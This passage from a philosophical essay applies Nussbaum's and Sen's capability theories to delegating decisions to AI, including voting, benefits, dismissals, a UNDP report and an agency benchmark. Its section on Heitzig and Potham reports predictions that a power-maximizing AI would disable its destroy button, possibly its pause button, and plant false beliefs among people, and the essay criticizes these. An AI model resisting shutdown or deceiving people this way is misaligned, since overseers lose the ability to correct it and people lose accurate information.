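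The EU's Platform Work Directive of 2024 goes further than Article 22. It requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a platform worker's account or contract, and workers can get an explanation and a review. Member states had until December 2, 2026 to put it into national law. The directive protects only people who work through platforms such as Uber. An office worker has to rely on Article 22, her country's employment law and the AI Act, which classes systems for dismissal and some kinds of task allocation as high-risk.

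Consent is a weak safeguard at work, because a driver who needs the income will agree to almost any terms the app shows him. London and Heidari make a similar point about online job markets, where a firm that controls access to the openings could demand private information from applicants who need the jobs. A worker's signature is therefore weak evidence that he could have refused. Under the test, a program may propose schedules and collect evidence of misconduct, but a person with real authority should hear the worker before deciding on a dismissal.

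### A vote

A voter may ask a chatbot what the parties stand for, and even which one suits her. She still fills in the ballot and can disregard the advice. Letting AI cast the vote is different, because political participation is one of the areas where Nussbaum demands equality.

Having AI systems vote on citizens' behalf could undermine equality even if each citizen still had one vote. Many of these systems would be copies of the same few models, so any bias would affect millions of ballots at once. Before the Dutch election of October 2025, the country's data protection authority tested four chatbots by giving them the views of supporters of many different parties. In 56 percent of cases, the chatbots put one of the same two parties first.

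Suppose a million Dutch voters had let one model vote for them, and a change to the model had moved 5 percent of those votes from one party to another. That would be 50,000 votes, and the two largest parties finished only about 30,000 apart. The company that made the change would have had more influence than any citizen, perhaps without meaning to. If the change was deliberate, it would be what London and Heidari call domination, in which someone has enough power over other people's circumstances or information to make them choose what he wants, whatever their own values.

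Security is a problem as well. A voter who had delegated her ballot could take it back before the next election, but she couldn't change a vote the system had already cast. Because ballots are secret, she might also be unable to check how it had voted.

Current law already bars AI from casting a person's vote. The EU's treaties require a free and secret ballot for the European Parliament. The Netherlands lets a voter authorize someone else to vote for her, but that person must also be a voter and may cast no more than two such votes along with their own. This rule fits Nussbaum's view well, since it helps people who are ill or abroad without letting anyone collect many ballots. The law controls voting advice less tightly. The AI Act treats systems intended to influence how people vote as high-risk, but this may not cover a general chatbot whose maker never intended it to give voting advice.

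A voter who always follows the chatbot's advice has nearly the same effect on the result as one who lets it vote for her. The test allows her to follow the advice but not to hand over her vote, because a voter who casts her own ballot can still change her mind in the booth. But if almost all voters stopped doing so, elections would have much the same problem as if chatbots cast the votes, and the only remedy under the test would be better and more varied advice.

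### When the machine decides better

One may object that the test forbids too much. If AI makes better decisions than people do, keeping people in charge will cause some of them to lose their health, income or jobs.

For a person's own decisions, the drawback is smaller than it seems, because the test lets her follow the AI system every time and forbids only forcing her to. London and Heidari help to explain why better judgment rarely justifies force. In their example, a man deep in conversation steps onto the wrong subway train and his friend drags him off. They consider such interference justified only if the friend knows what the man would choose by his own values, the man is missing some fact, the friend cannot tell him in time, and the means are proportionate. Automatic braking can meet these conditions when a driver is distracted. A diet app that locked the refrigerator would not, since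 it could show its owner how much sugar was in the cake.

A person can also arrange the interference herself. London and Heidari mention software that people install when sober to stop themselves from sending messages while drunk. The better AI is at explaining itself, the less often there will be reason to overrule someone without asking.

The objection is stronger for decisions that institutions make. Suppose 10,000 people are entitled to a benefit, and officials would wrongly refuse 8 percent of them while a program would wrongly refuse 3 percent. If officials decided every claim, 800 people would be wrongly refused instead of 300, and some of the additional 500 might go hungry. Nussbaum could hardly defend requiring officials to decide as a way of respecting those people.

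But the test doesn't require it. The program could decide all the claims first, and officials could then hear everyone it refused. If they corrected 200 of the 300 mistakes, only 100 people would wrongly go without. This is a better result than the officials or the program would achieve alone, and it gives a hearing to those who need one most.

The case would be harder if officials corrected no errors and only delayed payments. A claimant's interest in a human hearing would then conflict with other people's interest in eating. Nussbaum would call this a tragic choice and look for an arrangement that removed it, such as paying people while they wait for a hearing. If none could be found, her theory does not imply that a hearing must take priority over food.

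The objection fails altogether for voting. An AI system might know better than a citizen which party would raise her income, but it can't give her an equal share in deciding, which is part of what elections are for.

### Slow losses that cross no threshold

The opposite objection is that the test allows too much, because people can lose a lot in small steps. Suppose a man's score for practical reason is 9, the threshold is 5, and each decision he hands over to an app lowers his score by 0.3. After thirteen such decisions his score is 5.1, so he still has no complaint under the test. The fourteenth lowers it to 4.8. It would be odd to blame the company behind the fourteenth app, which did no more than the other thirteen.

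The first of London and Heidari's conditions has this weakness, since it requires only that some acceptable way of life remain. Under their second condition, a person can't gradually lose what she values as long as she goes on valuing it. If each step leaves her options at least as good for all her goals as those she had before, then so does any number of steps.

In the model, people's goals are fixed, but in practice they change. A woman who used to enjoy arguing about politics may let a chatbot form her opinions for a few years and stop caring about the arguments. She has then lost nothing that she now values. As with other adaptive preferences, her contentment doesn't settle whether her situation is good. She may also have lost some of the skill she would need to form her own opinions again.

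The test can deal with some of this if it covers all the decisions a person has handed over and compares her position now with where she began, rather than with where she was last month. A company that sells one app can't do that, but a public body could check every few years whether people can still understand, question and do without the systems they use.

The question about security also covers some gradual losses. A patient may be free to see a human doctor today, but if most other patients switch to an AI service, her clinic may close. Nobody would have taken away her choice on purpose, and each of the other patients was entitled to switch. For the option to be secure, someone has to keep the clinic open, which will probably cost public money.

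Nussbaum's theory gives no reason to call it unjust if people plan less of their lives than their parents did, as long as everyone stays well above the threshold, keeps equal standing as a citizen and can take decisions back from AI at any time. People can regret this change and campaign against it, but her theory of basic justice wouldn't entitle a government to forbid it.

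## Which decisions AI may take over on Sen's view

On Sen's view, the people of each society choose which decisions AI may take over, after considering what they want it for and hearing the arguments. Their answer holds for that purpose, and they may change it later. This reserves no decision for human beings in advance, whereas anyone who accepts Nussbaum's list can say before a debate starts that a machine may not cast a citizen's vote. A hospital following Sen's approach might let a program assign beds during an epidemic and give the job back to the nurses afterwards. A country short of interpreters might let AI translate at the tax office but not in a criminal court.

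A government can't simply announce that the public has agreed. The people the AI will make decisions about must be able to join the discussion and know enough about the AI to object to it. Sen also weighs the fairness of a procedure separately from its results.

### When the machine is right

A job center could use a program to predict which training course each unemployed person would choose, and then enroll them in it. Omar wants to be an electrician, the program predicts this, and the center enrolls him in the course for electricians. He is on the course he would have chosen anyway, but like Natasha when the guardians ordered her out, he had no say in it.

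A machine can decide correctly and still wrong someone by imposing the decision on him. Better predictions would put more people on the right course, but a letter asking Omar whether he wanted the place would do more for the process aspect of his freedom. Sen includes in this aspect citizens' freedom "to invoke and utilise procedures that are equitable", so Omar should also be able to complain if he thinks the program has treated him unfairly.

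A process can be fair without a human making the decision. A program that applies one published rule might be fairer than an official who saves the best courses for people from his own village. Sen says that fair process "could sensibly override" an exclusive concern with people's opportunities, not that it always must. People might reasonably accept automatic enrollment if it halved unemployment, but on his view they would have to decide that for themselves.

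### Agency in the 2025 Human Development Report

The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) publishes a regular report along with the Human Development Index, which Sen helped design. The 2025 edition, *A matter of choice*, is about AI. The next edition, *Human Development Report 2026*, came out on December 1, 2026, and is about people and nature.

The second chapter of the 2025 report starts from Sen's view that freedom is both the main goal of development and the main means to it. People express their agency in the choices they make, and the options open to them define their freedom. AI systems make choices of their own, unlike older machines, which carried out decisions that people had built into them. Nearly the same ranking program can pick the next song on a playlist or the next target for a weapon. UNDP argues that AI can't reliably make choices that fully reflect a person's goals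 and values, because it observes what she does but not why. This seems too strong for chatbots, since she can tell them her reasons, though she may not know all of them herself.

UNDP recommends handing a decision to AI only if doing so expands people's agency and freedom, not just because a machine seems able to make it. Hardly anyone wants to work out the chance of rain from raw weather data, and a forecast helps people decide whether to take an umbrella or when to plant. By contrast, a weapon that decides in an instant whether someone is a fighter or a civilian reduces the freedom even of people it never fires at, because those living nearby can't know whether carrying a backpack or leaving the house at night will count against them.

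The chapter ends with five pieces of advice:

- Start with simple, predictable systems.
- Use language models to help people past barriers of language and literacy.
- Automate and change things rarely, but explain and check them often.
- Pay special attention to AI that affects many people or filters their information.
- Look for uses in boring, repetitive choices.

For delegation, the most important advice is to change systems rarely. A woman may be happy with how a program decides for her today and have no way of knowing when it starts to decide differently. She is free to take the decision back but won't know she has a reason to. The advice about boring choices needs more care because people disagree about which choices are boring. An official may find his four-hundredth housing claim tedious, but the claimant doesn't. On Sen's view, she should have a say before anyone classes her claim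 as boring.

UNDP also commissioned a survey, the *2025 Global Survey on AI and Human Development* (2025). A polling company questioned about 1,000 people in each of 21 countries between November 2024 and January 2025, using web panels in Germany and the United States and telephone interviews elsewhere. Respondents rated how much freedom of choice and control they had over their lives, and how much they expected to have in five years as digital technologies, including AI, became a bigger part of daily life. The table gives the share who chose 8, 9 or 10 on a ten-point scale.

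| Countries' Human Development Index | High control now | High control expected in five years |
|---|---|---|
| Low or medium | 44.6% | 45.8% |
| High | 56.5% | 57.5% |
| Very high | 45.4% | 32.1% |

Only people in the most developed countries expected to lose control. UNDP says the causes are unclear but suggests that these people may have had more contact with AI, an explanation that doesn't fit its own figures well. In the middle group, an average of about 24 percent had used AI for education, health or work in the previous month, compared with 19 percent in the most developed countries, yet the middle group expected no loss. Age may explain part of the difference, since older respondents expected to lose more control than younger ones and rich countries have older populations. The survey measures people's expectations, which may turn out to be wrong.

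For Sen, a survey can inform public reasoning but can't replace it. IISD's *Human Development Report 2025 Shows AI's Potential to Reignite Development* notes that half of respondents thought AI could automate their jobs and six in ten expected it to have a positive effect on their employment. Someone answering such questions on the telephone can't ask who will get the money that automation saves, or change her mind after hearing from a neighbor who has already lost his job. In *What do we learn when we listen to the Global Majority*, Boy (2025) raises the related problem that if the effects of AI are a matter of choice, someone still has to decide who gets a say.

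### Counting the goals a person could reach

Jobst Heitzig, of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, and Ram Potham, an independent researcher, want to build concern for human capability into AI systems themselves, without a list of goods. They propose that an AI system should try to increase human power, which they measure by the range of goals people could attain. The system wouldn't try to find out which goals anyone has. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) gives a first version of the measure. In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026), they credit Sen's capability approach as their inspiration and derive a revised version largely from axioms.

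To calculate a person's power, the system first estimates, for each goal she might have, the probability C that she would reach it if she tried. The estimate takes account of her mistakes and of how other people behave, and the 2026 version reduces it slightly for goals that take longer. The system then squares these probabilities, adds them up and takes the logarithm to base 2:

power = log₂(C₁² + C₂² + C₃² + …)

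If she can be sure of reaching whichever of k goals she picks, her power is log₂ k bits. With two such goals she has 1 bit, and with eight she has 3 bits.

Because the probabilities are squared, power is higher when results are reliable. Mei can spend Saturday at the beach or in the mountains, and is sure to get whichever she chooses. Her power is log₂(1 + 1), or 1 bit. Suppose she instead chooses between two lottery tickets. One takes her to the beach or the mountains with equal chance, and the other to a museum or a theater with equal chance. She could end up in any of four places, but her best chance of reaching any particular one is one half. The sum of the squares is 4 × ¼ = 1, so her power is 0 bits. Without the squaring, both Saturdays would count as 1 bit. Heitzig and Potham think she has more power when she can count on the result, much as Wolff and De-Shalit think people need capabilities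 they can rely on.

The system must also compare gains and losses between people. In the basic setting, it divides 1 by each person's effective number of goals, adds up the results and tries to keep the total low. If Ana and Ben can each choose between two goals, the total is ½ + ½ = 1. If Ana is left with only one goal, her part rises to 1, so the total stays above 1 even if Ben gets a million goals to choose from. Heitzig and Potham chose this setting to protect a person's last choice between two things.

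This protection weakens as more people stand to gain. If Carl also starts with two goals, the total is 1.5. Taking Ana's choice away and giving Ben and Carl five goals each lowers it to 1 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 1.4, which the system would count as an improvement. Heitzig and Potham prove that a higher setting protects Ana against gains by more people. By their formula, protecting her against gains by a million others would require a setting of about 20, compared with the basic setting of 1. An entitlement on Nussbaum's list doesn't depend on how many people would gain from violating it.

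### What such a system would do

Heitzig and Potham work out the system's likely behavior in very simple situations. The system would limit the length of menus, because people more often pick the wrong thing from a long list. Six items is roughly the best length for someone who would find the item she wanted on a list of six about 60 percent of the time. The system would also commit to reacting predictably to commands, so that people could plan around it, and it would sometimes ask for confirmation. With a mistake rate of 10 percent and a small penalty for delay, asking once raises a person's discounted chance of getting what she meant from 0.89 to 0.96, but asking a second time lowers it slightly.

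The 2025 paper includes one experiment, set in a small simulated grid. A locked door blocked a simulated person, and the robot got rewards only for increasing human power. In all five training runs, it fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way, without knowing which cell the person wanted to reach. This shows that the idea can work in a toy world, but Heitzig and Potham leave larger tests to later work.

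The measure first departs from Sen by treating all goals alike. A shopper who can be sure of getting any of ten brands of washing powder has log₂ 10, or about 3.3, bits of power. A woman who can choose between becoming a doctor and becoming a farmer has 1 bit, though Sen would say that she has the more important freedom. The designers could fix this by leaving washing powder out of the set of goals or by giving some goals more weight, but then they would be making a list after all. The result also depends on how finely they divide the goals. Splitting "lunch" into twelve dishes increases a person's measured power even if her options stay the same. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that a convenient choice of goals or level of detail could lead to wishful thinking.

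The measure also leaves out much of the process aspect of freedom. One of its axioms makes a person's ability to reach a goal depend only on the probabilities of what happens. Those probabilities can be the same whether a burst pipe or a group of guardians forces Natasha out of her flat. A designer could add "nobody ordered me about" to the goals, but it would be one goal among thousands.

The most serious departure concerns who makes the final decision. Heitzig and Potham predict that if the system has a pause button and a destroy button, it would usually disable only the destroy button, because destroying the system would permanently end its help. It might even disable the pause button if people relied heavily on the system. It might also give people false beliefs about one another when true ones would leave them less able to reach their goals. For example, it could tell each of a hundred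 farmers that the other ninety-nine were saving water, so that all of them would save it. Everyone might benefit, but on Sen's view people are entitled to debate whether to keep such a system, to know the facts while they do so, and to scrap it even if they will regret it.

Heitzig and Potham report these predictions themselves. They are unsure whether all such effects are undesirable, suggest a penalty for misleading people about one another, and call for independent critics to challenge the whole approach. They also publish every setting in the formula, so a parliament could in principle debate how strongly to protect Ana. Sen objects to burying value judgments in a mechanical, "valuationally opaque" convention. The power formula is mechanical but less opaque than most such conventions. It would conflict with Sen's method if engineers chose the settings for everyone and the system then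 prevented anyone from changing them.

### Scoring chatbots on human agency

*HumanAgencyBench*, by Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025), is a more modest attempt, which tests existing chatbots for six kinds of behavior that may support people's agency. It defines human agency as the capacity to shape one's future willfully by acting in one's environment. Sturgeon and colleagues had a language model invent 500 user messages for each behavior, 3,000 in all, and sent them to 25 models. Another model graded each reply, starting from ten points and deducting some for each fault.

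| Behavior | What the invented user does | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Ask clarifying questions | Asks for something but leaves out crucial information | 24.2% |
| Avoid value manipulation | Holds an odd value, such as a love of palindromes, and faces a choice in which it conflicts with, say, money | 42.1% |
| Correct misinformation | Writes a paragraph containing one false statement | 39.6% |
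| Defer important decisions | Asks the model to make a major life decision and intends to act on the answer | 39.2% |
| Encourage learning | Asks for guidance without the answer | 33.5% |
| Maintain social boundaries | Proposes a personal or professional relationship | 33.0% |

Anthropic's models did best overall and scored 59.5 percent for deferring important decisions, compared with 17.8 percent for xAI's. But Anthropic's models did worst at avoiding value manipulation, with 25.1 percent. When users asked for a major decision, the models typically expressed hesitation and then recommended something anyway. The newest models in the study, such as GPT-5, have since had several successors, so the scores are weak evidence about current chatbots.

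The six behaviors don't all require the same attitude to users. A model scores well on value manipulation by going along with what the user wants, and on important decisions by refusing to do so. A man who has thought for a year about leaving his job and now wants a straight answer may find the refusal patronizing. Sturgeon and colleagues accept that some users will prefer models with lower scores, and warn developers not to treat the scores as a target.

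In this respect Sturgeon and colleagues are close to Sen, who likes lists that serve a stated purpose and stay open to revision. They differ from him in how they handle disagreement. When 468 people graded 900 of the replies, each person agreed only weakly with the average of the others (0.32 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The grading model agreed better with the average person, at 0.58. Sturgeon and colleagues reasonably take this as support for using the model as a grader. Some of the people may have been careless or lacked the necessary knowledge, but if they disagreed about what supports a person's agency, Sen would want to hear their reasons before anyone averaged their grades.

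### Treatment, benefits, work and votes

The verdicts below are inferences from Sen's principles, not his own conclusions. They cover the same four decisions as the test drawn from Nussbaum's list.

On both Sen's and Nussbaum's views, a competent adult may follow an AI system's treatment plan as long as she can refuse it. Sen also distinguishes well-being from agency, so on his view the plan should serve her aims as well as her health. For example, a woman who runs a food bank may want to put off a knee operation until spring so that she can help people who need food in winter. A system that plans only for her knee would serve her well-being but hinder her agency.

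The two views differ more over a region with no doctor. Sen can rank treatment by AI above no treatment without first saying what level of care is adequate. Nussbaum would also prefer AI treatment to none, but if the care fell below her threshold, she would say that every patient still had a claim of justice. Sen's comparison is enough for a health ministry that has to choose this year, but Nussbaum's threshold gives patients a stronger complaint against the ministry if the program is still all they have in ten years.

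An AI program that handles benefit claims might check those from the east of a city more strictly because fraud is more common there. It makes fewer mistakes as a result, and every honest claimant eventually gets the full amount. But a woman on the east side of the dividing street waits six weeks for her money, while a woman in the same situation on the west side gets hers in two days. If both have enough to live on while they wait, and the boundary doesn't follow race, religion or caste, Nussbaum's threshold gives the first woman little ground for complaint. Sen's view does give her one, for the same reason that he opposes giving women less medical care than men for the same illness. The city could still defend the strict checks, but it would have to justify them to the people on the east side.

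Sen's view is less definite on hearings than the threshold test. A society that followed Sen might decide, after open debate, to give up hearings in return for faster payments. He could ask whether claimants had taken part, whether people elsewhere would accept the reasons, and whether anyone could reopen the question. If so, he would have no list of capabilities to use as grounds for overruling the decision.

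Drivers at a bus company may remember a manager who gave the good routes to his friends and dismissed people he disliked. They might prefer that a program with published rules assign the routes and even decide on dismissals. The threshold test would still require a human hearing before any dismissal. Under Sen's method, the drivers could choose for themselves, perhaps for a trial year.

This difference matters only when workers can speak freely. Drivers who may lose their jobs for criticizing the program haven't discussed it openly, however many vote for it. Those most likely to face dismissal also need a say, since a majority with secure jobs could vote away a protection it doesn't expect to need. Where these conditions are missing, as they probably are for many people who get their work through an app, Sen has much the same reason as Nussbaum to insist on a human hearing.

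On both Nussbaum's and Sen's views, AI should not cast people's votes, but the reasons partly differ. Nussbaum's main reason is equality. For Sen, voting is also one of the ways people revise their other decisions. If they let AI choose their medical treatment and it goes badly, they can vote for a party that will change the rules, but they lose that remedy if AI also casts their votes.

Sen's view is also stricter about advice than the threshold test, which lets citizens follow a chatbot's advice at every election. If nearly all of them do, the election no longer reflects what people think after hearing one another's reasons. Sen's method depends on that exchange of reasons, so on his view this would be a loss even if every voter remained free and equal.

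Researchers have also begun to use AI models in place of human respondents in opinion research. UNDP notes that the method is cheap and that the models' answers often resemble those of real people, including on voting preferences. But the models may reflect some cultures better than others, and they can't supply views missing from their training data. On Sen's view, even perfect predictions wouldn't be enough, because discussion can change what people think. A model might correctly predict that 60 percent of a town opposes a new clinic, but some opponents might stop opposing it if they learned in a discussion that the clinic will treat children.

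### If AI runs the discussion

All these verdicts depend on people deciding together what AI may do, and AI already influences how they decide. UNDP describes how machine learning ranks and filters the posts people see from one another, mainly to sell advertising. Two people who type the same search may get very different results. People who post also adapt to the ranking, for example by using more emotional language.

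A country might hold a long debate about whether to regulate these rankings. Nobody silences the critics, but their posts are long and careful, and few people click on them, so the program shows them to even fewer people. Parliament does not regulate the rankings, and ministers say that the public has considered the matter. The ranking program has influenced the decision about its own regulation, though nobody intended this.

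People such as editors, party leaders and village elders have always filtered public discussion. Filtering alone doesn't make discussion worthless, or Sen's method could never have worked anywhere. But while people can buy two newspapers and see what one has left out, they can't easily compare what a ranking program shows them with what it shows their neighbors, and a company can change the program quickly.

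Keeping AI out of public discussion would also exclude some people. A village meeting whose members speak four languages may need AI to translate, and someone who can't read may use it to follow a debate in the newspapers. UNDP reports that AI has done better than human mediators at finding common ground.

Sen usually counters a narrow debate by asking how the matter looks from a distance. This works less well when people in different countries consult the same few models. UNDP cites research that found ChatGPT's answers closer to those of people in the United States and culturally similar countries than to those of people in, for example, Libya and Pakistan. An American who asks a chatbot about the death penalty may only get back his own view, though a Pakistani may at least get a foreign one. People also can't rely on chatbots to point out their errors. In the tests by Sturgeon and colleagues,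 the typical reply neither corrected the false statement nor repeated it.

A society could check for such effects by bringing together a few hundred citizens, chosen by lot, for a weekend with printed evidence from both sides. If their conclusions were very different from those of the online debate, this would be a reason to suspect the filter, though having more time to think might also explain the difference.

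Rules of procedure can protect the discussion only if people have certain capabilities. Sen could propose such rules without naming any capability. The law could require companies to publish how they rank posts and forbid a regulator to rely on an AI system to summarize the evidence about that same system. It could also make every transfer of a public decision to AI expire after five years unless people renewed it. But published criteria are useless to people who can't understand them, and a debate about renewal will achieve little if nobody can still judge how well the AI has decided.

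Sen's method already requires free speech, education and political participation, but the debate about rankings suggests that these are not enough. The critics had full freedom of speech but no real opportunity to reach other citizens, who themselves had no real opportunity to find and test opposing views. Sen would have to protect these two capabilities as well, whatever a majority concluded, because a debate held without them couldn't show that people don't need them.

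So Sen's view can't protect public reasoning from AI without first settling on a list of capabilities. This list would still be much shorter than Nussbaum's, with no place for play or contact with nature, and people could go on arguing about what each item required. But Sen would have to reserve for human beings the decision whether to take back what they have handed to AI. They may hand over a decision for as long as they like, provided they keep the power to reclaim it. Heitzig and Potham's system would violate this condition by disabling the button that destroys it, even if everyone was better off with the system.
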